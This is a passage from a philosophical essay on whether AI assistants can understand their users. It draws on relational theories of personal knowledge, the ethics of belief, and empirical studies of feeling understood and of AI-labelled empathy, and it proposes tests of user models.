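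A related system, *PACMI* (2026), tracks which memories depend on others. When one becomes invalid, the system reconsiders those that depend on it and keeps the old ones as history. This would be useful for Mira. If the assistant inferred a fear of failure from her refusals, and she then explains them, the note should lose its support, along with any advice based on it. In the benchmark test of *PACMI*, however, the researchers supplied the links between memories, whereas a real assistant would have to work out for itself why it had concluded that Mira was afraid.

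All this work concerns something simpler than what M did. Chao and colleagues represent a user at time t as a set of attributes, such as health or location, each with a current value:

S_t = {v_t(a) | a ∈ A}

When someone moves from Seattle to Portland, the value of "location" changes, but the set of attributes A stays the same. M had to replace the attribute itself, because she concluded that "vulgar" had always been the wrong word for D, not that D had become less vulgar. A system could get a perfect score on *STALE* and still be unable to replace an attribute in this way.

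### What would count as reconsidering

To test whether a system can revise its view of someone, researchers should start with a view that is plausible but wrong. They could give an assistant several months of Mira's messages, along with the note that she fears failure, and then vary what she tells it.

| What Mira says | What a good response would involve |
|---|---|
| "I've moved to Leeds." | Changing her location and anything that depends on it |
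| "I would have to rank my friends." | Considering a new reason and going back over the earlier refusals |
| "That note is insulting." | Asking what is wrong with it before drawing a conclusion |
| "I'm never cautious about anything." | Comparing this with her questions about fixed-rate mortgages |

The remark about ranking her friends is the most important. To pass, the assistant would have to apply a description that wasn't in its notes to what it already knew. It might see that her refusals and her mortgage questions are unrelated, and that she can be careful with money without being afraid to lead a team. It should then predict that she would consider a post without the ranking duty, and stop offering encouragement she doesn't need. These changes should last into later conversations in which she doesn't mention the subject.

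A harder version would follow Murdoch more closely by giving the assistant no new information. Researchers would ask it to look again at its description of Mira and say whether it was fair. They would need to do the same with descriptions that were already accurate, because an assistant that changes its mind whenever anyone questions it hasn't reconsidered anything. The judges should include some people who know Mira well, and none of them should know which description came first. Researchers should also give the task to human colleagues, who may do no better, since even M could have kept her first opinion of D for life.

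The main AI assistants let users delete stored information. This helps protect privacy, and Mira may have good reasons to want a note gone without arguing about it. But if she deletes "fears failure", the refusals that led to it may still be in her old chats, and a system that interprets them as it did before could write the same note again. Other notes that depend on it, such as one to use a gentle tone about promotions, may also remain.

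A product could avoid some of this by recording that Mira rejected the explanation and why. The system could then learn from her objection, but the product would also be storing a sentence about her that she wanted to remove. The record wouldn't by itself show that the system had changed its judgement of her. Similarly, if a friend told Mira that she was afraid of failing, and she objected, the friend might promise never to mention it again, but she could reasonably wonder whether they still thought it.

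## Whether understanding requires a relation between two parties

Mira and the friend who thinks she is afraid of failing will probably come back to the subject. She can ask where the idea came from, the friend can ask what she would call it instead, and one of them may concede something. Some philosophers think that understanding Mira consists in having this kind of conversation with her, so nobody could understand her without her taking part. A natural alternative is to see the conversation as a way of finding out about her.

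*Being Understood in Empathy*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, defends the view that two people build understanding together by comparing and revising their interpretations, rather than by representing mental states accurately. On this view, each person has to respond to the other's interpretation and accept that their own may be wrong.

One reason to think understanding requires a relation between two parties is that people often don't finish a thought until they talk about it. Mira may never have decided whether ranking her friends is wrong or whether she only fears their resentment. When a friend asks if she would do it in secret, she realizes she wouldn't. Before the question, there may have been no answer for a user model to get right. But once she answers, someone listening at the next table knows her reason too. So a conversation can create part of what there is to understand about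 a person, but others can understand that part without having taken part in it.

### Buber's tree

The philosopher Martin Buber (1878–1965) gave the relational view its best-known terms in *I and Thou* (1923). Risser (2019) explains in *Hearing the Other* that in an I-It relation, which is one-sided, we know or use something. In an I-Thou relation, two parties meet directly, perhaps without a word. Buber thought this meeting comes before any sense of being a separate self.

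Mira's assistant has an I-It relation to her when it consults its notes to choose a tone, and Mira has one to the assistant when she uses it to check her spelling. Human friends also relate to each other this way at times. Buber thought that nobody can stay in an I-Thou relation for long, and that every Thou becomes an It again.

Buber didn't restrict the I-Thou relation to human beings. He wrote that he could enter into it with a tree, and that he didn't know whether the tree was conscious. If a tree qualifies, an AI assistant might too, but that would tell us little about whether it understands anyone. Buber's friend Franz Rosenzweig complained that Buber had reduced all of authentic life to this one relation. Rosenzweig also persuaded him to treat speech as an essential part of it, which is more useful here because we can examine speech.

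### Quarrels and demands

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take to people. When we take the participant attitude, we expect some goodwill from them, resent its absence and feel grateful when they show special concern for us. When we take the objective attitude, we see a person as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained" (quoted at length in Marušić and White, 2018, *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*). Strawson thought that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can fight them but not quarrel with them, and can only pretend to reason with them.

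An assistant that decides Mira fears failure, and words every message to keep her calm, is managing her. Mira also manages the assistant when she rephrases a request until she gets what she wants. Strawson accepted that people sometimes take the objective attitude to one another, for example to make policy or to relieve the strain of involvement.

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) turns the idea of expecting something from a person into a theory of claims. In his main example, someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad and that he can end it, which any bystander could also tell him. Or you could demand that he move. That gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. By making it, you treat him as someone who can recognise your authority and must answer for ignoring it.

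When Mira tells her assistant to stop bringing up failure, she makes a demand of this kind. If the assistant then mentions it 80 per cent less often because it has raised its estimate of how much the subject annoys her, it has responded to a preference but not to a demand.

Two people can also address each other without demanding anything. *The Practical Significance of the Second-Person Relation* (Lewis, 2019) criticises Darwall's theory and defines second-person relations simply as relations between individuals who knowingly interact. *The Second Person* (2014), edited by James Conant and Sebastian Rödl, criticises writers in different fields for borrowing the term from one another without knowing one another's work well. An AI system might therefore stand in a second-person relation in one sense of the term but not in another.

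### Juan, Julia and a meeting in the forest

Some recent philosophers have tried to say exactly what it takes to know a person. Benton, in *Epistemology Personalized* (2017), imagines Juan and Julia, who have sat on the same large committee for years. Each knows the other's name, role and opinions, but they have never spoken to each other. Benton thinks that they know a great deal about each other but don't know each other. On his account, one person, S, knows another, R, personally only if:

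- S and R have had contact in which each affected the other;
- S treated R as a "you";
- R treated S as a "you".

Treating someone as a "you" means offering them some of one's own thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions, and attending to what they offer in return, or at least mostly intending to. Benton adds that one person knows another only if the other also knows them, though one may know the other better. A distant stalker doesn't know his target in this sense, however much he has learned about her.

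Benton describes the minimum for knowing someone, while Bonnie Talbert had earlier described what it takes to know someone well. According to Benton, she thinks that people who know each other well have "shared worlds", built up through many and varied dealings, and that each has learned the skill of dealing with the other. She also thinks the other person "must consent to be known".

In *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, Benton uses a puzzle that Richard Sharvy published in 1974 to show what mutual contact adds. Lucy writes her name on a rock in a forest while Benjamin watches from a hiding place. When she leaves, he writes his name while she watches from her own hiding place. She then comes back to write something else, and he watches again. By now Benjamin knows that Lucy knows that he knows she is there, and they could keep adding layers forever. But if they come face to face,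 they learn something simple that covers every layer, which each could express as "We see each other." An onlooker could learn that Lucy and Benjamin see each other, but that isn't quite what the two of them have learned.

Mira and her assistant could end up in the same situation as Lucy and Benjamin. The assistant saves a note about her, she finds it in her settings, and the assistant records that she looked. But if a friend told her outright, "I've always thought you were afraid of failing," it would be in the open between them.

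Farkas (2023) denies that the second-person perspective gives us a distinctive kind of knowledge. In a passage Benton quotes, she writes that interpersonal knowledge is "not strictly speaking knowledge" and belongs to the study of relationships. If she is right, Lucy and Benjamin may start a relationship when they meet, but they don't gain a kind of knowledge of each other that observation couldn't provide.

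### Whether an assistant can be the other party

Mira's assistant meets Benton's contact condition, because each affects what the other writes. Mira may well treat the assistant as a "you". It is less clear that the assistant treats her as one, since it would need thoughts or attitudes of its own to offer her. Dennett's account of belief allows in principle for it to have them, while people who think LLMs have no mental states will deny that it does.

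Benton briefly considers someone who has chatted online for weeks with a new friend, begins to suspect that the friend is an AI bot, and suspends judgement about whether they know anyone at all. But Benton supposes only for the sake of the example that the bot isn't a person, so his account doesn't settle whether an AI system could be the other party in the relation.

The requirement that Mira also know the assistant raises different problems. Benton thinks that if someone with amnesia completely forgets a friend, the two no longer know each other, even though the friend remembers everything. By that standard, an assistant without a memory feature would be a stranger to Mira at the start of every chat. A memory feature might help the assistant keep knowing her, but she also has to know it. She can learn its habits, but the same LLM talks to millions of other people and the company may replace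 it next month, so it isn't clear who or what she has come to know. Talbert's consent condition also raises a problem, since ChatGPT has saved many of its memories without an explicit request.

It is harder still to see how anyone could hold an assistant to what it says. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that LLMs make no commitments. When people talk to an LLM, only the people enforce standards of correctness and answer for what happens, and the LLM's output counts as a reason or an assurance only if they treat it as one. In Fenoglio's view, making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice whose members can challenge one another and suffer consequences if they can't back up what they said. No improvement in an LLM's abilities could put it in that position, just as judging every offside correctly doesn't make a spectator the referee.

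Cappelen and Dever, however, claimed in 2025 that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic agent. If so, it can presumably assert things, and people who assert something normally commit themselves to defending it. Fenoglio mentions other writers who think that a sufficiently complex system could have the rationality and normative judgement that moral agency requires. He also discusses experiments in which LLMs correctly described tendencies that training had given them, and considers such findings the most direct challenge to his view. He replies that an accurate report about oneself is not yet a commitment that others can challenge.

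That seems right about self-reports. If the assistant tells Mira that it will probably mention failure again, it has forecast its behaviour without promising her anything. But Fenoglio's main argument has a limit, because a football association can appoint the spectator as a referee. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. At present, if an assistant breaks its word to Mira, she can complain to the company, but there is no agreed way to make the assistant itself answer for it.

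Researchers could at least test whether an assistant treats a claim as belonging to a particular person. Suppose it has promised Mira not to tell anyone at her firm that she applied for a job elsewhere. Her manager, who uses the same assistant, asks it whether she has. The researchers would vary whether telling him could still harm her and whether she has released the assistant from its promise. If the assistant is only avoiding harm, it will tell him once the information is harmless, but if it treats the claim as Mira's, it will keep quiet until she releases it, even if the manager says the promise no longer matters. Passing this test wouldn't convince Fenoglio that the assistant had made a commitment, because he thinks no behaviour could show that.

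### The biographer and the novel reader

Someone could understand Mira without being in a position to make or answer claims, just as a spectator can see an offside as clearly as the referee does.

A biographer may spend ten years on the letters and diaries of a man who died before she was born. She can explain why he broke with his closest friend, and what might have reconciled them. Benton accepts that a biographer could in principle know more facts about her subject than he knew himself, but thinks she would still admit to lacking an important kind of knowledge, because they never met. She lacks acquaintance with him, but Benton's argument doesn't show that she fails to understand him.

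A reader of George Eliot's *Middlemarch* can likewise understand why Dorothea wants to marry the elderly scholar Casaubon, even though her sister can't. The reader can't speak to Dorothea, so Benton denies that they know each other, though he notes that the philosopher Eleonore Stump allows personal knowledge of fictional characters and of the dead. The novel is a weaker counterexample than the biography because Eliot's text establishes all the facts about Dorothea. The biographer writes about a real man, and a newly discovered letter could prove her wrong.

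A defender of the relational view might reply that the man wrote his letters to other people. The biographer depends on what the man revealed in those relationships, so understanding him still requires some relation. Most biographies do depend on their subjects' relationships, but as a source of evidence, and anyone, including an LLM, could read the letters afterwards.

A person can also have a relation with someone without understanding them. In another of Benton's examples, a conman called Conrad spends a long time deceiving Beatrice. She has talked to him often, and Benton concludes that she knows him personally, even though most of her beliefs about him are false. So a relation of Benton's kind isn't enough for understanding, and the biographer's case suggests that it isn't necessary either.

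### What the dead man can't receive

The relational view is more convincing as an account of the good of being understood, which people also want, than as an account of understanding itself. However well a biographer understands her dead subject, he can't correct her, feel less alone or benefit in any other way. Understanding someone is therefore different from giving them the good of being understood, and the biographer's case helps show which proposed criteria belong to each.

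| Criterion | What the biographer can do | What she could give only to a living person |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Work out what he would have done in other circumstances | A chance to respond to the prediction |
| Grasp of reasons | See why his choices made sense to him | An explanation in which he recognises himself |
| Interest | Keep investigating after she has enough for the book | Concern that he can rely on |
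| Independent standpoint | Disagree with him, or let his letters persuade her | An argument in which he can answer back |
| Revisable judgement | Drop a description that turns out to be unfair | An answer to his objections |
| Second-person relation | Nothing | Someone he can make claims on and get to know |

The middle column contains nearly everything people ordinarily mean by understanding someone. The right-hand column explains why Ava was disappointed when her spouse answered "Noted". Her spouse knew her reasons but gave her very little response.

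The two columns do affect each other. A living subject's objections would make the biographer's account more accurate. The good of being understood also depends on the understanding being accurate. A friend who listens warmly but has Mira's reasons wrong gives her company and sympathy without understanding her.

*Being Understood in Empathy* treats the feeling of being understood as an integral part of empathic interaction, so it would reject the division. We could reserve the word "understanding" for what two people achieve together, but we would then need another word for what the biographer has, and we could still ask whether an AI system has that.

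### A 60 per cent chance of keeping a promise

Mira can't expect everyone who understands her to spend an evening talking about it. But people may owe her something whenever they form beliefs about her. Marušić and White argue that we can wrong people by what we believe as well as by what we do.

This is puzzling, because the fact that a belief would insult Mira is no evidence that it is false. Too little evidence for the belief is already a good reason to give it up, and morality seems to add nothing.

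Marušić and White answer that there is more than one reasonable way to reach a belief. Suppose your partner has betrayed your trust and promises not to do it again. You can believe them, distrust them, or consider what kind of person they are and estimate a 60 per cent chance that they will keep the promise. The estimate may be sensible, but in making it you neither believe nor distrust *them*. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, Marušić and White hold that we are entitled to accept what a rational person tells us unless we have special reasons for doubt. When taking someone's word and weighing the evidence would both be reasonable, morality can require us to take their word.

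One could object that an earlier betrayal is the sort of special reason that removes this entitlement. The people who most want others to believe them may then have no claim to be believed. Marušić and White argue only that we can wrong people by failing to believe them, not that we always do.

Marušić and White develop the argument with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker used earlier. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring she gave her missing fiancé. She shows it to the fiancé's father, Herbert, as evidence of foul play, and he replies that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. His prejudice makes him misjudge the evidence, but they think he mainly wrongs Marge by explaining her suspicion away instead of answering it. People who reason together owe each other a response to the reasons they give. Marušić and White compare Herbert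 with a snob who decides that a woman's genuine Rolex must be a fake. The snob's contempt for her is objectionable, but his mistake about the watch doesn't seem to wrong her.

An assistant that attributes Mira's moral objection to fear treats the objection the way Herbert treats Marge's suspicion. If Fenoglio is right, the assistant doesn't wrong her, because it can't owe anyone anything. But her employer and the company that makes the assistant can owe her something.

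### The guard on the press

Predicting what people will do often doesn't wrong them. A doctor may expect a patient to forget some of her pills, even if she promises not to, and prescribe one a day instead of three. The doctor can tell her why, and she can agree, because people's forgetfulness gives her a reason to prefer one pill too. Marušić and White accept that it can be right to take the objective attitude, for example toward a scientist who defends a failed research programme because he can't bear to admit that his life's work came to nothing.

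Mira may have to predict people in her own job. Imagine that she is designing a safety guard for a type of press. There are 200 operators, each of whom runs a press 1,000 times a day for 250 days a year. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each time that the operator reaches in to free a jammed part, the number of incidents she should expect in a year is:

200 × 1,000 × 250 × 0.000001 = 50

That is about one incident every four years for each operator. They could all sincerely promise never to reach in, and most of them would keep that promise for the year. Mira should fit the guard anyway. Fitting it doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and the operators would have good reason to complain if she relied on their promises instead.

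However, she might wrong an operator if he told her that the guard was making the parts jam and she treated this only as a sign that he was likely to remove the guard. Her prediction could be correct, but she would not have addressed the problem he reported.

Mira's firm can likewise plan for her to refuse a fourth offer. But suppose she has written to her manager that she would consider the post without the ranking duty, and he takes her off the list without replying because a program estimates a 95 per cent chance that she will refuse. She can object to that even if the estimate is accurate.

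## What feeling understood can and cannot show

Mira knows her manager hasn't replied to her, but it is harder for her to tell whether anyone has understood her. Suppose she complains to her assistant about the third offer, and it writes back that some things at work are worth more than a title. She feels understood. The reply fits her reason for refusing, but it would fit just as well if she had refused so she could get home to her children by five.

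Her report that she felt understood is some evidence that she was, but warmth, flattery or a vague remark can also make people feel understood. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often people say they feel understood when someone has misunderstood them.

Suppose 90 per cent of users say that an assistant understands them when it has their reasons right, and 60 per cent say so when it has them wrong. If we start out thinking that the assistant is as likely to be right as wrong, a user who feels understood raises the probability that it is right only to:

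(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

A user who says "You don't understand me" lowers it to:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20

With these made-up percentages, a complaint is stronger evidence than praise. We don't know the real percentages for AI assistants, but psychologists have compared how understood spouses feel with how well their partners actually understand them.

### What newlyweds knew about each other

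*Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being* (Pollmann and Finkenauer, 2009) reports a study of 199 newlywed couples, nearly all Dutch, surveyed about two months after the wedding and again nine months later. Each partner rated statements such as "My partner understands me well" from 1 to 5. The researchers tested what the partners actually knew by having them answer the same questions about themselves and about each other. The questions covered 30 personality traits, whether they would order each of 12 restaurant dishes, how readily they forgave, and which of 15 kind or hurtful things they had done to each other in the past week.

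The partners did know each other fairly well. On average they were right about nine of the 12 dishes, where guessing would give six. But people who felt more understood did not have partners who knew them better. Across seven measures of what the other partner knew, the correlation with feeling understood was never stronger than 0.08 in either direction. People who felt they understood their partner thought they had answered more of the questions about their partner correctly, but they hadn't.

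Feeling understood predicted well-being, but partners' knowledge of each other had only a few weak, scattered links to it. Feeling understood correlated at 0.44 with how well people thought the couple got on, 0.49 with intimacy and 0.57 with trust. Feelings of understanding and being understood also helped predict how these ratings changed over the next nine months. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers the crucial role of feeling known* describes seven later studies in which feeling known by someone predicted satisfaction with the relationship better than feeling that one knew them.

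Pollmann and Finkenauer point out that their measures may not have matched, because the statements about understanding were broad and the knowledge questions were narrow. A wife may say that her husband understands her because he knows why she quarrelled with her sister, even if he has no idea whether she would order fried shrimp. The study shows that people can feel understood, and be happier for it, without their partner having a particularly accurate picture of them. But since none of the questions covered reasons like the wife's, it doesn't show that feeling understood is unrelated to whether someone grasps our reasons.

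### One reply, two labels

What people believe about the source of a reply also affects how understood they feel. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared messages from an AI system with messages from people, and varied the source recipients were told about independently of the real one. The AI system's messages made recipients feel more heard, and it was better at detecting their emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two kinds of message did about equally well when the labels were accurate, so the AI label roughly offset the advantage of the AI system's wording. Kleinert and colleagues found a similar pattern for closeness. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one if they believed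 the AI was human, but labelling it as AI reduced the closeness.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and read a reply. AI generated every reply, to remove any difference in wording, but the researchers attributed each one to either a human or an AI. Participants rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, though less so if they suspected that AI had helped to write them.

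In the first of these studies, the two groups' empathy ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study as a class project at Stanford, with a newer LLM and 272 participants. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, though both groups gave high ratings, averaging about 9.2 out of 10 for "human" replies and 8.5 for "AI" ones.

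The label affected some kinds of empathy more than others. Zhao asked separately about understanding someone's perspective, sharing their feelings and caring about them. The label clearly lowered ratings for sharing and caring. The difference for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the label mattered mostly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

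### When the AI label does no harm

Some studies have found that people don't rate a reply lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In *Third-party evaluators*, 556 people judged replies to other people's stories and still preferred the AI replies when they knew who or what had written them. But they were onlookers, and someone who reads a condolence letter sent to a neighbour can admire the style without minding whether the writer meant it.

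In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) tested people who needed the support themselves. In one study, 499 people told a chatbot about a recent unpleasant encounter. Half believed they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline. Afterwards, they rated the empathy they received from 0 (less than expected) to 100 (more than expected), with 50 meaning as much as expected. The average was 71.9 for people who knew it was a chatbot and 65.5 for those who thought it was a person. In another study, with 294 people, the averages were 59.3 and 50.1, and those who knew it was a chatbot also found its support more effective.

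These results are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues, because a reply can exceed someone's expectations without seeming more empathic. In Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot study, people rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.4 out of 7 and AI's at 2.7. A reply that everyone rated a 5 would therefore exceed expectations for a chatbot but fall short of them for a person. Some people in the "human" group may also have guessed that they were talking to a chatbot. Neither study included a question about whether people felt understood.

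Raveendhran and Foulk also found that people worry less about what an AI thinks of them. In another study, 600 people imagined arriving late at work and having a supervisor speak to them rudely. They then heard the same recorded words of support, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. Those who believed it was an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5) and felt less stressed (2.97 against 3.39). So some of the comfort people get from a chatbot may come from thinking that nobody is judging them. Mira might well prefer that comfort after a bad day, though it is nearly the opposite of being read, which requires someone who judges what we mean.

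### Prejudice, or something the words don't carry

One of the two main explanations for the lower ratings in the experiments by Yin and Rubin and their colleagues is prejudice. People may be marking the reply down because they think a machine wrote it, when it shows just as much understanding under either label.

People distrust content labeled as AI-generated even in matters that have little to do with feelings. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in which the label made news headlines seem less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic, though no harder to follow, when they believed it came from AI. Naming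 a human and an AI as joint authors lowered the ratings by about as much as naming AI alone. AI's lack of human feeling doesn't easily explain this, since a person had supposedly taken part. But Altay and Gilardi found that people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did all the work, and patients may likewise assume that the doctor only pasted in the text.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* is a reply to Anat Perry, an empathy researcher who worked on Rubin's studies. It argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. Someone who avoids therapy because they dislike psychologists may miss something that would help them. If this is right, Mira could be understood without feeling that she was, and her low rating would be a mistake.

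The other explanation is that people value something beyond the words themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that this is partly effort. A friend who sits through a difficult conversation with us gives up time and energy.

Shared feeling may matter too. If a colleague who once had to draw up a redundancy list tells Mira, "I know how that feels," she learns something about him, but the same words from her assistant may be false. So the label can change what she learns from a message even when the wording is the same, and she isn't prejudiced if she takes the label into account.

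We can't tell from people's choices whether those who choose a human over an AI want shared feeling or are merely prejudiced against AI, because either could lead to the same choice. In an experiment that Perry described to Nautilus, 40 per cent of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot, saying they wanted someone who could truly understand them, share their emotions and care for them. The other 60 per cent preferred the chatbot. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* also found a gap between what people chose and what they rated best.

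An experiment could separate the explanations by checking the accuracy of the replies and varying how much effort a human author made. Participants would privately write down why they made a difficult decision, then describe the situation to a correspondent without giving the reason. Judges would select the replies that correctly identified the written reason. The researchers would attach one of three labels, which the judges would not know, to each of these replies, and ask participants whether the reply got their reason right and whether they felt cared for.

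| Label on the reply | If people are prejudiced against AI | If people value effort and shared feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who had faced a similar decision and spent 20 minutes on the reply | High for accuracy and care | High for accuracy and care |
| Someone who picked the reply from a list in a few seconds | High for accuracy and care | High for accuracy, low for care |
| An AI system | Low for accuracy and care | High for accuracy, low for care |

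Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the ratings would fall in between. The evidence for prejudice would be strongest if people rejected a reason they had written themselves when it was shown to them labeled as an AI's.

### Asking users

Counting the people who turn to AI for support is easier than counting those who feel understood by it. The Association for Psychological Science cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13 per cent of adolescents said they had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. This use doesn't show that they felt understood, since people can confide in something without thinking it understands them, as they do with a diary.

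The wording of the question matters a lot. If a survey asked, "Does your AI assistant understand you?", one person might say yes because it can make sense of his misspellings, while Mira might say no because it keeps calling her cautious. "My partner understands me well" is clearer when said of a spouse, because people rarely use it to mean that their spouse can follow instructions.

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) divided the question of whether users feel understood into seven parts, including whether an LLM had recognised their feelings, grasped their point of view and kept track of what they had said before. They had 109 office workers rate the LLM's replies in 695 of their own conversations with it. A single poor reply substantially lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation. Another LLM, given the conversations, predicted 49 per cent of the users' five-level ratings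 exactly. Users often explained their ratings by citing expectations that didn't appear in the conversation, so the ratings partly reflected what each user had hoped for.

### Richard Dawkins's novel

In May 2026 Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, published two essays about his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that Dawkins gave Claude a novel he was writing. He saw in its response "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told Claude it must be conscious. He named it Claudia and treated it as a friend. He wrote that confessing something shameful to it would embarrass him almost as much as confessing to a human friend. Most of Raveendhran and Foulk's participants would probably have felt less embarrassed.

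Dawkins is a better witness than most people who say that an AI understands them. He knows what he was trying to do in his novel, and a subtle comment on it would be hard to produce from general knowledge about novelists. But as the author, he may also be swayed by praise. Gleick assumes that Claude's comments on the book were fulsome, but notes that the essays don't reveal them. Without the text, nobody else can judge how subtle they were.

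Even excellent comments from Claude would show that it understood the novel, not that it understood Dawkins. A good critic can know why a chapter works without knowing why its author quarrels with his friends. Dawkins also inferred consciousness directly from understanding. Several philosophers who think LLMs understand what people say to them would want a separate argument for consciousness.

Gleick compares Dawkins's reaction to Claude with people's response to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for keywords and turned the user's own statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how it worked, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. ELIZA had almost no user model, so people can feel that they are talking to a sympathetic listener when the program knows hardly anything about them. Dawkins's being moved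 therefore isn't enough to prove him right about Claude, though he could still be right, since Claude can do a great deal that ELIZA couldn't.

He could test his reaction by comparing three comments on the novel without knowing their sources: one from an LLM that had read the whole text, one from an LLM that had seen only a summary and been told to admire the book, and one from a human editor. If the summary-based comment moved him just as much, the feeling didn't depend on a close reading of his book.

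### One sketch for 39 students

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed in 1949 how easily people accept a general description as a personal one. He gave 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each a sketch with their name on it. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well it described them at about 4.3 on average. They had all received the same sketch, which Forer had put together largely from a newsstand astrology book. It told them, for instance, that they were sometimes sociable and at other times reserved.

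Nearly everyone is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, so the students were right to agree with the sketch. But they had no other sketch to compare it with, and they mistakenly treated it as evidence that the test had detected something particular to them.

LLMs may be especially good at producing sentences like Forer's. The psychologist Mark Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that he thinks AI's apparent empathy works like the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton had hundreds of people at a livestock fair guess an animal's weight, and the average of their guesses was very close. In Thornton's view, an LLM similarly combines what many people have written to comfort one another, which averages out their individual clumsiness.

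That may be why so many people like the replies. But Galton's crowd were all guessing the weight of the same animal, whereas the people whose words trained an LLM were comforting thousands of different people about different things. Averaging their words produces something that suits most people in distress, but it doesn't help anyone work out why Mira is upset.

### Picking out one's own description

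Asking Mira to pick out her own description from several written about other people is a better test than asking her whether it feels right. Her assistant would write a short account of what matters to her at work, along with accounts of four engineers with similar careers, each based on that engineer's own chats. Researchers would remove names, places and projects, match the five accounts for length and warmth, and ask Mira which one was hers.

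The other accounts have to be about engineers similar to her, because otherwise she could find hers just by looking for the one about an engineer. She should also rate how well each account fits her before she chooses. If she gives all five a 4 out of 5, the accounts are as generic as Forer's sketch.

One correct choice wouldn't mean much, since Mira has a one-in-five chance of guessing. If 40 people took the test, about eight would choose correctly by luck, and 16 or more would do so only about three times in a thousand. If 90 per cent of people could pick out an accurate account and 20 per cent would pick the right one by guessing, a correct choice would raise the probability that an account is accurate from 0.5 to:

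(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

That is a good deal more than the 0.60 that she provided by saying she felt understood.

The accounts should leave out anything the engineers have already told the assistant, because the engineers would recognise their own sentences. Flattery is less of a problem, as long as all five accounts are equally flattering.

Mira might also fail to recognise an accurate account of herself, so researchers could give the same five accounts to her oldest friend. If the friend chooses the assistant's account of Mira and Mira doesn't, that account may describe something she hasn't noticed about herself, or it may contain a mistake her friend has also been making for years.
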